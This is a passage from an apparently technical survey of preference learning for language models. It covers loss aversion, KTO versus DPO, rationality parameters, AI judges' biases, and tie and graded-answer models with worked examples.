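A Bradley–Terry reward model can fit these choices. It learns a gap of 2.25 for the two bad answers and a gap of 1 for the two good ones, because the reward it fits is the utility after loss aversion. But a developer who sees only the choices cannot tell whether the underlying scores of the bad answers also differ by 2.25. As with the function $g$ in Xiao and colleagues' model, determining the underlying score requires information beyond the choices.

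A researcher could avoid this problem by moving the reference point. One group of labellers would see an excellent example answer and another group a poor one, and both would then compare the same pair of answers. If the example sets the reference point, the pair will look bad to the group that saw the excellent answer and good to the other group, and loss aversion will make the first group's choices more consistent. The table gives the predicted choice rates for a one-point difference in score. Its last column gives roughly how many judgements each group would need to make for the expected difference between the groups to reach two standard errors.

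| $\lambda$ | Both answers good | Reference midway | Both answers bad | Judgements per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 73% | 84% | 90% | 40 |
| 1.96 | 73% | 81% | 88% | 60 |
| 1.31 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 460 |
| 1.07 | 73% | 74% | 74% | 8,400 |

The experiment would need little data to detect loss aversion if it is as strong as Tversky and Kahneman estimated. At the lowest estimate, loss aversion would be hard to detect and would also matter very little.

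A positive result could still mean either that the labellers weight losses more heavily or that they are less noisy when they compare bad answers. When both answers are bad, the choice rate depends on $\lambda$ and the rationality parameter only through their product. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports the same problem with gambles, where the fit recovers only the product of loss aversion and decisiveness when every outcome is a loss.

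Labellers may instead judge each answer against the other one. If the first answer's score is higher by $d$, it is a gain of $d$ relative to the second, and the second is a loss of $d$ relative to the first. The utility gap is

$$v(d) - v(-d) = d + \lambda d = (1 + \lambda)\,d.$$

With $\lambda = 2.25$, loss aversion multiplies every gap by 3.25. A labeller would then choose an option that scores one point higher 96% of the time, but so would a labeller without loss aversion whose rationality parameter was 3.25. Since the unit of the underlying score can't be inferred from choices, no number of comparisons would be enough to detect loss aversion in this case. The same is true if labellers compare accuracy, tone and length separately and add up the results, because the factor $1 + \lambda$ applies to every feature. Curvature, which replaces the gap $d$ with $d^{0.88}$, would still change the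 shape of the curve that relates score to choice, but $\lambda$ would remain only a multiplier.

Seeing two answers side by side probably encourages people to judge one against the other, so ordinary preference data may contain very little information about loss aversion. No published experiment appears to vary the reference point for people comparing chatbot answers, and the numbers in the table are still predictions.

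### How KTO works

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method that Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced, trains a language model on individual answers with good/bad labels. It starts from a quantity that DPO also uses, the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become under training:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the reference policy. This divergence equals the average of $r_\theta$ over the answers the model currently produces, so an answer is above the reference point if its $r_\theta$ is above that average.

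KTO then calculates a value for the answer:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is good,}\\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if the label is bad.} \end{cases}$$

A logistic function replaces the power function because the power function made training numerically unstable. Both are concave above the reference point and convex below it. A larger $\beta$ makes the logistic function level off closer to the reference point. Two weights, $\lambda_D$ for good answers and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones, replace the single loss-aversion coefficient. The loss for each answer is its weight minus its value, so training makes good answers more likely and bad answers less likely.

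Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the reference point is 0.2. Suppose also that training has tripled the probability of the polite email from the earlier example and cut the curt email's probability to a third of what it was. The polite email's $r_\theta$ is $\ln 3$, or 1.10, so its value is $\sigma(0.5 \times 0.90) = 0.61$ and its loss is 0.39. The curt email's $r_\theta$ is $-1.10$, so its value is $\sigma(0.5 \times 1.30) = 0.66$ and its loss is 0.34.

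Calculating the reference point exactly would take a lot of computation, because the model would have to generate new answers at every step. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to the next prompt and averages $r_\theta$ over these mismatched pairs. The reference point for the whole batch is this average, or zero if the average is negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased but argue that a person's reference point would also be biased, towards answers they had judged recently. That may be true, but the shortcut is mainly meant to save computation.

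Many preference datasets contain pairs of answers rather than good/bad labels. To use them, Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that every chosen answer is good and every rejected answer is bad, which turns $n$ pairs into $2n$ labeled examples. They call this assumption naive. If both answers are excellent, one of them is still labeled bad. Asking people to label each answer directly avoids this problem, although they may have a stricter threshold for one label than for the other.

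KTO also responds differently from DPO to surprising labels. Its gradient is proportional to $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, where $u = \beta(r_\theta - z_0)$, so it is largest at the reference point and shrinks in both directions. At $u = -5$, a label of "good" has less than 3% of its maximum effect, whereas DPO responds at almost full strength to a pair with an implied gap of $-5$. KTO therefore learns little from most examples that the model gets badly wrong, much as training with a Cauchy or lapse link does. This helps when the label is a mistake, but the model may never learn a difficult example whose label is right.

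### Weights that favour gains

KTO's default weights are $\lambda_D = \lambda_U = 1$, so the method named after Kahneman and Tversky has no loss aversion unless a developer adds it. The recommended settings lean the other way. With $n_D$ good and $n_U$ bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally found it best to choose weights such that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}.$$

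If there are equal numbers of good and bad examples, the good ones should have 1 to 1.5 times the weight of the bad ones. A loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 would make this ratio 0.44. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that producing good outputs matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks, and that a ratio below 1 may suit tasks such as preventing toxic answers.

They also tested this directly by halving $\lambda_D$ while keeping $\lambda_U$ at 1, a ratio close to the loss aversion that Brown and colleagues found in people. Accuracy fell from 53.5% to 47.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 52.6% to 30.5% on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Doubling $\lambda_D$ also lowered accuracy, to 43.0% on GSM8K and 45.3% on BBH. Both changes slightly raised the score on a programming test.

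Even with unequal weights, KTO does not exactly reproduce the loss aversion of prospect theory, where $\lambda$ applies to any outcome below the reference point. KTO's weights depend on the label instead, so a good answer has weight $\lambda_D$ even while its $r_\theta$ is below the reference point. The two definitions agree only if training moves every good answer above the reference point and every bad one below it.

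Later work uses the weights mainly to balance the data. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* adapts KTO's loss to robot-control tasks where each stretch of behaviour is labelled safe or unsafe. It sets the two weights from an adjustable ratio and the numbers of safe and unsafe examples, without measuring how people weigh danger against success.

### Comparisons with DPO

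The best-known result for KTO comes from fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with KTO and with DPO, for one pass through the data. The KTO model solved 53.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with 40.0% for the DPO model. KTO also scored higher on BBH, 52.6% to 44.1%, but the two were within a point of each other on tests of general knowledge and programming. DPO did better on a multilingual question-answering test, 36.5 to 31.2. When trained on only one answer from each pair, and so half the data, the KTO model still solved 50.0% of the GSM8K problems.

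DPO was a weak baseline here, since the model had already solved 39.0% of the problems before either method was applied. In other experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Without prior fine-tuning, KTO did significantly better than DPO on the Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. With one Llama model, KTO still did better than DPO after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good answers and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate.

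Paid annotators also compared 214 answers from each model with the answers in a human-written dataset. They preferred the KTO model's answer 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1%, a significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rates were 65.2% and 60.0%, a difference that was not significant.

Ethayarajh and colleagues then changed parts of KTO to see which ones mattered.

| Version | GSM8K | BBH |
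|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| No reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| Curve bends downwards everywhere, as in DPO | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| Straight line | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |

Replacing KTO's curve with DPO's removed most of KTO's lead, although the model still learned from individual labels. The lead therefore seems to come mainly from the curve leveling off below the reference point, which limits the effect of surprising labels. Evidence for the reference point itself is weaker. All the reported GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, as they would be if the test had 200 problems. A drop of 4 points would then be less than one standard error.

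Better handling of contradictory labels may also explain KTO's lead. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer A to B, but the reference policy produces B four times as often as A. With $\beta = 1$, the best DPO policy still favours B by 2.7 to 1, because the labellers' odds of 1.5 to 1 only partly offset the starting odds. KTO with equal weights moves the policy towards A. But Ethayarajh and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ in most experiments, where DPO multiplies the starting odds of A by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and favours A by 14 to 1. DPO's failure to favour the majority's choice therefore probably explains little of KTO's lead, unless the reference policy was extremely lopsided.

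Independent comparisons have been less favourable to KTO. In *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) report win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares a system's answers with those of a baseline.

| Model | KTO | DPO, run by Wang and colleagues | DPO, published earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
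| Mistral-7B | 24.5% | 20.5% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.1% | 41.2% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.7% | 68.8% | 67.8% |

KTO beat DPO on one of three models in the new runs and on none when compared with the earlier DPO scores. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences between the two sets of DPO scores to the version of GPT used as judge, so the benchmark is not very stable. In Kim and colleagues' 2026 experiments on the MATH benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model solved more problems with KTO than with DPO. KTO may have an advantage in maths that does not extend to general conversation, but these studies used different models and data.

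Wang and colleagues also tried learning a separate reference point for each prompt. Their loss pushes the chosen answer's score above this point and the rejected answer's score below it. On AlpacaEval 2, the method beat their own DPO runs by 2.6 points on Mistral and 1.4 on Gemma and tied on Llama. On a harder set of technical questions, it did worse than DPO for two of the three models. In one example, the chosen answer to a prompt about machine learning scored $-11.3$, while the reference point for a prompt about prime numbers was $-10.8$. Using that reference point for both prompts would have classified the chosen machine learning answer as bad. But these scores did not involve a reference policy, so they probably varied more between prompts than KTO's do.

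### What makes a loss "human-aware"

Ethayarajh and colleagues use KTO to illustrate a broader category, which they call human-aware losses. A loss belongs to this category if it measures each answer's reward from a reference point, passes the difference through a value function that never decreases, and averages the results with weights that do not depend on the model being trained. They prove that DPO and PPO's usual loss both qualify. For DPO, the reference point is the rejected answer and the value function is $\log \sigma$. They suggest that these methods work well partly because they reflect human biases.

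The evidence comes from comparing two human-aware methods, DPO and a simplified version of PPO, with two methods that are not human-aware. The human-aware methods did at least as well at every model size, but the difference was significant only for models with 13 billion parameters or more. Four methods are a small sample, and they also differ in many other ways.

The definition is also broad, because it doesn't require loss aversion or any particular curvature. The straight-line version of KTO satisfies it because its value function never decreases, yet that version scored 6.1% on BBH. Satisfying the definition therefore can't explain good performance by itself, and a method can satisfy it without resembling human judgement.

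Better benchmark scores do not show that the value function describes people. A maths problem has the same correct answer whether or not the labeller is loss-averse, and tolerance for mislabelled examples would improve training even if the labels came from a faulty machine. Testing the value function would require using it to predict human judgements, for instance by checking whether people's ratings level off above and below a reference point as the curve implies. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves write that the value function for money gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive the quality of text, and that the term "human-aware" does not imply that a simple loss captures human behaviour.

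### The level that comparisons leave out

A more fundamental argument for good/bad labels is that comparisons don't show how good the answers are. Ethayarajh and colleagues show in their Theorem 4.2 that adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the choice rates nor the best policy, but does change the value a person gets from each answer if the reference point stays fixed.

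Suppose two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference point is 0. With a logistic value function and $\beta = 1$, their values are 0.73 and 0.50. If both rewards are 4 points lower, the values are 0.05 and 0.02. Labellers prefer the first answer 73% of the time in both cases, even though they would be unhappy with either answer in the second. No number of comparisons between the two answers could therefore reveal whether the model handles the prompt well or badly.

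The theorem depends on the reference point being fixed. If people judge each answer against the average answer to the same prompt, the reference point also falls by 4 and the values do not change. A fixed standard seems plausible for someone who needs working code, since code that does not run is useless even if the alternatives are worse, but less plausible for someone choosing a birthday poem.

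Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why KTO's lead was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. But in that experiment KTO learned from pairs that the researchers had split into good and bad answers, so the labels added no information about absolute quality. The theorem gives a reason to collect good/bad labels directly, but it doesn't explain why KTO sometimes beats DPO on the same pairs.

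### Uncertain outcomes in robotics

Prospect theory's predictions are most distinctive when people choose between actions with uncertain results. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) applied the 1992 version of the theory to human–robot interaction. They note that people tend to choose a guaranteed \$100 over an 80% chance of \$130, although the gamble is worth \$104 on average. In their user studies, a prospect-theory model predicted this kind of suboptimal behaviour more accurately than the usual model of a noisily rational person. This is direct evidence about people, but it supports the theory as a whole rather than loss aversion in particular, and their example gamble involves no losses.

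The gamble shows why the weighting function matters. With an exponent of 0.88, the curved value function alone still slightly favours the gamble. A common formula for the weight that people give to a probability $p$ is

$$w(p) = \exp\big(-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}\big).$$

With $\gamma = 0.61$, an 80% chance counts as only 67%, which is enough to make the certain \$100 more attractive.

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, used this model in Bradley–Terry reward learning. Their simulated robot moved among pedestrians and chose from seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. They simulated each action 50 times to estimate how often it led to a collision, how close the robot came to people and how much progress the robot made. A simulated user then compared actions either by their average reward or according to prospect theory. One prospect-theory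 user had Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, and another had a $\lambda$ of 3 and distorted probabilities more strongly.

When the user followed prospect theory, a learner that assumed prospect theory chose better actions on new scenes than one that assumed average reward, and its choices improved steadily with more data. When the user went by average reward, the learner that assumed average reward did better, because prospect theory's extra parameters only made learning less efficient. Tung and colleagues have not yet tested with people whether matching the model to the user helps.

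They suggest that the simpler learner explains cautious choices by distorting the reward, and the distortion could be large. For example, suppose a collision is the only possible loss, the curve has no bend, $\lambda$ is 2.25, and $\gamma$ is 0.69, Tversky and Kahneman's value for losses. A 1% chance of collision then counts as 5.7%, and loss aversion multiplies its effect by 2.25, so the user acts as though a collision were about 13 times as bad as it is. At a 50% chance, the factor is only about 2. A learner that assumed the user maximizes average reward would need a different collision penalty for each level of risk. A penalty learned from rare collisions would make the robot far too cautious in a crowd, where collisions are more likely.

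A developer cannot tell from choices alone whether a person's weighting of losses and risks is a mistake or a preference, so it is unclear which quantity the robot should maximise. A developer who regards loss aversion as a mistake would remove it and train the robot on the underlying reward. But a pedestrian who dislikes a 1% chance of being hit may want a more careful robot, and would find the robot reckless if the developer treated that preference as an error.

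### Loss aversion in AI judges

Language models now supply many of the labels that developers train on. For example, GPT-4 annotated the answers in UltraFeedback, the dataset behind KTO's 13.5-point lead on GSM8K. A value function based on human psychology would suit such data only if the labeling models shared that psychology.

Language models show little sign of loss aversion when choosing between gambles. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked nine chat models to choose between a guaranteed amount and a 50:50 gamble, with stakes of up to £12. Estimates of $\lambda$ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, well below the usual human figures. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found values near 1 for reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models under neutral conditions. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), $\lambda$ was above 1 for some models and below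 1 for others, and prospect theory could not describe the choices of two models at all.

How a researcher asks the question can matter more than the choice of model. When Marks and Vollberg asked the models to rate how one outcome would feel, without showing them any others, eight of the nine rated gains more intensely than equal losses, which is the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. The ratings also levelled off much faster than people's do as the amounts grew. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the amounts. One of them now rated gains and losses equally intensely, and the other rated losses slightly more intensely.

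If a language model evaluates answers to prompts the way it evaluates sums of money, it may apply a different value function when it labels answers good or bad one at a time than when it compares them in pairs. Developers who train with KTO on AI labels would then get different results depending on how they collected the labels. But a model's response to losing £10 is only indirect evidence of how it evaluates a factual error in an essay.

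Prompts can also introduce loss aversion. Yechiam and Tarabeih told two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, about experiments in which people had been either loss-averse or more sensitive to gains. The models adopted whichever tendency the prompt described. For Qwen, the average $\lambda$ was 1.74 after a description of loss-averse people and 0.94 or less after a description of people more sensitive to gains. The stated number of participants, 43 or 10,583, made almost no difference.

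The researchers then gave the models abstracts of real meta-analyses. GPT-4o's $\lambda$ was 1.09 without any abstract, 1.79 after Brown and colleagues' abstract and 1.04 after the abstract that reported almost no loss aversion. Qwen's $\lambda$ changed much less, from 1.17 after Brown and colleagues' abstract to 1.05 after the other. Yechiam and Tarabeih interpret this as models copying a bias even when a paper describes it as a bias. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of the copying may have come from following that instruction. A developer who tells an AI judge to imitate loss-averse people might therefore get loss-averse labels, with the degree of loss aversion depending on which study the prompt describes.

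## How reliable and how strong a judgement is

A choice rate depends on the utility gap and the judge's reliability, and comparisons of a single pair can't separate the two. Developers can estimate reliability from other evidence or collect more than a choice. Ties, graded answers and response times carry some information about how strong a preference is.

### The rationality parameter

If $\kappa$ stands for the rationality parameter, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

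$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big).$$

With a gap of 1, a judge picks the better answer 62% of the time if $\kappa$ is 0.5, 73% if it is 1 and 95% if it is 3. At $\kappa = 0$ the judge picks at random. With a low positive $\kappa$, the rate rises more slowly as the gap grows but still approaches 100%, whereas a lapse rate caps it below 100%.

If every comparison has the same $\kappa$, changing its value only rescales the reward, and adjusting the drift penalty can offset this. The value of $\kappa$ matters when the learner has prior beliefs about the size of the rewards, when it combines several kinds of feedback, or when some judgements are more reliable than others.

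Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the formula with the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best. They assume that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by $\varepsilon$ on average. Of the many patterns of choice that fit this assumption, they take the most random one (the one with the highest entropy), because it adds no further assumptions. In that pattern, the probability of each option is proportional to $e^{\kappa r}$, and $\kappa$ falls as $\varepsilon$ rises.

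This argument is weaker for pairs than for long lists of options. With two answers a distance $d$ apart, the average shortfall $\varepsilon$ is $d$ times the probability of picking the worse one, so $\varepsilon$ determines the choice rate without any appeal to entropy. With a shortfall of 0.27, the better answer is chosen 73% of the time at a gap of 1 ($\kappa = 1$) and 93% of the time at a gap of 4 ($\kappa = 0.66$). If the shortfall were the same for every pair, the probability of picking the worse answer would fall only in inverse proportion to the gap, as it does under the Cauchy link.

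A constant $\kappa$ does follow if the limit applies to the judge's total shortfall over all pairs. Maximising the total entropy under that limit requires

$$\ln \frac{P}{1-P} = \kappa\, d$$

for every pair, with the same $\kappa$ throughout. This describes a judge who makes fewer mistakes where mistakes cost more. That is plausible for someone who rations their effort, but it is a substantive assumption about people.

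### What a wrong value or a wrong bias costs

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether estimating $\kappa$ is worthwhile. They simulated people who gave feedback in small grid worlds by comparing routes, demonstrating them or stopping a robot partway. To estimate $\kappa$, they gave each simulated person four known rewards to pursue and collected five responses per reward. They then inferred an unknown reward from five more responses. When the simulated people were very noisy, the inferred rewards were much better with the fitted $\kappa$ than with $\kappa$ fixed at 1, and about as good as with the true $\kappa$.

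Overestimating $\kappa$ did more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a learner is considering two equally likely rewards, one that puts A two units above B and one that puts B two units above A. The first is correct, but the judge picks B by mistake. The learner then favours the wrong reward by 1.2 to 1 with $\kappa = 0.1$, by 7.4 to 1 with $\kappa = 1$, and by about 22,000 to 1 with $\kappa = 5$. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise developers who can't estimate $\kappa$ well to choose a lower value.

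A low value can still make learning worse if the learner chooses what to ask. In one simulation, people were a hundred times more rational in comparisons than in demonstrations. A learner that assumed $\kappa = 1$ for both gave demonstrations too much weight and comparisons too little, so it chose less useful questions.

The same study included seven real people. Fitting $\kappa$ improved learning from their demonstrations, which they gave using deliberately slippery controls. It made no difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. The evidence that fitting one overall $\kappa$ improves learning from comparisons therefore comes mostly from simulations.

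Real mistakes are often biased in one direction, which a multiplier can't represent. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion, and inferred their rewards from their actions in 20 random decision problems with 64 possible rewards each. When the learner knew the type and strength of the bias, it could often infer more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. With enough data, every bias except loss aversion made people more informative than perfectly rational ones at some strength.

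A driving simulation shows how a bias in a driver's planning can help a learner infer the driver's reward. The driver had one of four possible rewards, which gave different weights to speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever reward they had, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if their reward gave enough weight to speed. Watching these three-step drivers removed about half of the learner's uncertainty about the reward.

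When the learner wrongly assumed that people were noisily rational, the resulting loss was much larger than the differences between biases. The learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to avoid most of this loss.

Ghosal and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the noisy-rational model. Fitting $\kappa$ helped even when their simulated people were short-sighted or cared only about the most intense moment, though not when they were optimistic. One likely reason for the difference is that Chan and colleagues fixed $\kappa$ at 10, which makes a learner treat biased choices as strong evidence. A fitted value would usually be lower, so the learner would draw weaker conclusions from those choices. But a lower $\kappa$ doesn't correct for the bias, and in Ghosal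 and colleagues' simulations a learner given the true bias often did much better than one that only fitted $\kappa$.

### A different value for each comparison

If labellers share a bias, collecting more labels only makes the wrong answer look more certain. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every bank teller who is active in the movement is also a bank teller.

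Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to reduce the influence of such judgements by giving each comparison its own $\kappa$. A language model reads the prompt, both answers and the human's choice, and estimates the probability $D_i$ that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rationality parameter for that comparison is then

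$$\kappa_i = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D_i)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold at which trust falls to one half and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. Because $D_i$ depends on the answer the person chose, someone who avoids the trap in the Linda problem keeps a high $\kappa$.

This can outweigh a biased majority. Suppose three in four labellers choose the biased answer. If $\kappa$ is the same for everyone, the best fit always favours that answer, and with $\kappa = 1$ it leads by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If the biased choices have $\kappa = 0.1$ and the sound ones have $\kappa = 1$, the sound answer leads by about 1.6. With this three-to-one split, the sound answer leads whenever the $\kappa$ of the biased choices is less than a third of the $\kappa$ of the sound ones.

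Horter and colleagues used this 3-to-1 ratio in their main experiment, which covered 29 types of bias. After training with variable $\kappa$, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the untrained model and less than 2% for models trained with fixed or random values of $\kappa$. With five biased choices for every sound one, the model trained with variable $\kappa$ still gave the unbiased answer 53.5% of the time. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, did not change significantly.

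The researchers constructed these labels instead of collecting them from people. They took questions with a known unbiased answer and marked the biased answer as preferred in most copies. The method depends on how well the language model recognises each bias. Variable $\kappa$ improved accuracy over a fixed value by more than 80 points where the model was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point where it was close to guessing. The researchers also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find types on which the model was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those. The main comparisons are with fixed and random values, so they don't show whether varying $\kappa$ works better than deleting the suspicious judgements.

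Correcting for bias also risks treating an unusual preference as an error. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism and limit the method to biases that psychologists have long studied. Correction is easiest to defend for a probability question with a correct answer. If someone prefers a cautious investment, it is much less clear that a language model should discount their choice as loss aversion.

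### Judge noise and drift in DPO's coefficient

DPO has a single coefficient, usually called $\beta$, which developers think of as the weight of the drift penalty. It also contains the judge's reliability. Let $\Delta$ be the log-odds by which the trained policy favours the chosen answer beyond what the reference policy did. The implied reward gap is $\beta\Delta$, so a judge with rationality $\kappa$ prefers the chosen answer with probability

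$$\sigma(\kappa\beta\,\Delta) = \sigma(c\,\Delta), \qquad c = \kappa\beta.$$

A drift penalty of 0.1 with $\kappa = 1$ therefore gives the same loss as a penalty of 0.05 with $\kappa = 2$. Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that comparisons can't separate the penalty from $\kappa$ unless something else fixes the unit of reward.

Kruzhilov does separate $c$ from a third quantity, the speed of training. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to $\Delta$ has size $c\,\sigma(-c\Delta)$, which starts at $c/2$, so a small coefficient also means small steps. If learning effectively stops once the gradient falls below some tolerance $\tau$, the policy ends up at

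$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{c}\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{c}{\tau} - 1\Big)$$

when $c$ is above $2\tau$, and never gets going when it is below. The distance is greatest at about $c = 4.6\tau$. In theory a smaller coefficient should let the policy move further from the reference, but at a fixed learning rate this holds only above that peak.

Experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model showed this pattern. After training with plain gradient descent, the divergence from the reference policy was 0.83 per token at $c = 0.002$ and 0.54 at $c = 0.01$, while at very small values of $c$ the policy hardly changed. Adaptive optimizers, which most developers use, hide much of the effect by rescaling the steps.

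The problem isn't visible in the loss, which depends only on the product $c\Delta$. In one pair of runs, the validation losses were nearly identical, but one policy had diverged about three times as far from the reference as the other. The two policies' win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. Kruzhilov subtracts $\ln 2$ from the loss and divides the result by $c$, which leaves the best policy unchanged but stops $c$ from scaling the training steps. Without this change, a developer who lowers $c$ because the labellers seem noisy may mainly be slowing down training.

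### Ties

The simplest way to learn how strong a preference is is to let labellers declare a tie. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties in 1967, and Roger Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970. Both models use $v_i = e^{r_i}$.

In the Rao–Kupper model, the judge calls a tie whenever the perceived difference is smaller than $\ln\theta$ in either direction, where $\theta \geq 1$. This gives

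$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{v_1}{v_1 + \theta v_2}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2-1)\,v_1 v_2}{(v_1+\theta v_2)(v_2+\theta v_1)}.$$

Davidson instead treats the tie as a third option whose strength is proportional to the geometric mean of the other two:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2+\nu\sqrt{v_1v_2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{v_1v_2}}{v_1+v_2+\nu\sqrt{v_1v_2}}.$$

The Rao–Kupper model reduces to Bradley–Terry at $\theta = 1$ and the Davidson model at $\nu = 0$, where ties are impossible. At $\theta = 2$ and $\nu = 1$, both models predict a tie a third of the time when two answers are equally good, but they differ in how quickly ties become rarer as the gap in quality grows.

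| Utility gap | Rao–Kupper: win / tie / loss | Davidson: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 1 | 58% / 27% / 16% | 51% / 31% / 19% |
| 2 | 79% / 15% / 6% | 67% / 24% / 9% |
| 4 | 96.5% / 2.6% / 0.9% | 86.7% / 11.7% / 1.6% |

The difference matters to the many developers who discard ties. In Davidson's model, the remaining choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly, so discarding ties loses data but doesn't distort the estimated gaps. In the Rao–Kupper model, discarding ties exaggerates the gaps, because close calls tend to become ties and are dropped. With $\theta = 2$, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 1.31 and a true gap of 4 as 4.67.

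Either formula can replace the logistic link in DPO, with $\beta\Delta$ as the utility gap. A tie then pulls the implied gap towards zero, where the trained policy produces the two answers in the same proportion as the reference policy.

Jinghong Chen and colleagues tested the Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO on machine translation and summarisation in 2024. Adding tied pairs to the training data made ordinary DPO perform worse, but did not harm the other two versions. Training with ties also kept the policy closer to the reference, even with ordinary DPO. The main benefit therefore seems to be that developers can keep tied pairs and get less drift from the reference policy, rather than a large gain in quality.

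### Graded answers

In many datasets, labellers grade how much better the chosen answer is. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, for example, use seven grades from $-3$ (the first answer is much worse) to $+3$ (much better). Developers have often handled these grades with rules of thumb. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring a larger reward gap for stronger preferences, with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Other developers give strong preferences more weight in the loss, or treat each grade as a choice rate such as 95% or 65%.

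Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replace these rules with a threshold model. The judge perceives the utility gap $s$ with logistic noise and reports whichever grade's interval it falls into. If a grade covers the interval from $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ to $\zeta_{\text{high}}$, its probability is

$$\sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}} - s).$$

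Seven grades need six thresholds, which the training procedure learns together with the reward. The Rao–Kupper model is the special case with three grades and thresholds at $\pm\ln\theta$.

If the thresholds are at $\pm 0.5$, $\pm 1.5$ and $\pm 3$, a judge gives the top grade 12% of the time when the gap is 1 and 73% of the time when it is 4. Over the same range, the share of judges who prefer the better answer rises only from 73% to 98%. Grades therefore remain informative even when nearly everyone picks the same answer.

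The model still ties the size of a gap to the amount of noise. In the earlier example, two answers differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. If 90% of labellers call the correct one "slightly better", the interval for that grade must be at least 5.9 units wide, because with a narrower interval logistic noise would push more than 10% of the judgements into neighbouring grades. An interval that wide would suit few other comparisons, so a good model might need both thresholds and a different $\kappa$ for obvious differences.

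The unit of reward can also drift during training. If a reward model puts every training example in the right interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 always lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues saw the thresholds grow without limit in practice, so they added a penalty on large thresholds. The size of the fitted rewards therefore depends partly on that penalty.

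The researchers trained reward models from three language models on each of the two datasets and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which measure how often a reward model scores the better answer higher. The threshold model with symmetric thresholds had the best overall score in 7 of the 12 combinations of language model, dataset and benchmark. It also predicted grades more accurately. On 448 held-out comparisons from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The best results for reward models trained with the older rules, with thresholds fitted afterwards, were 16.1% and 48.7%.

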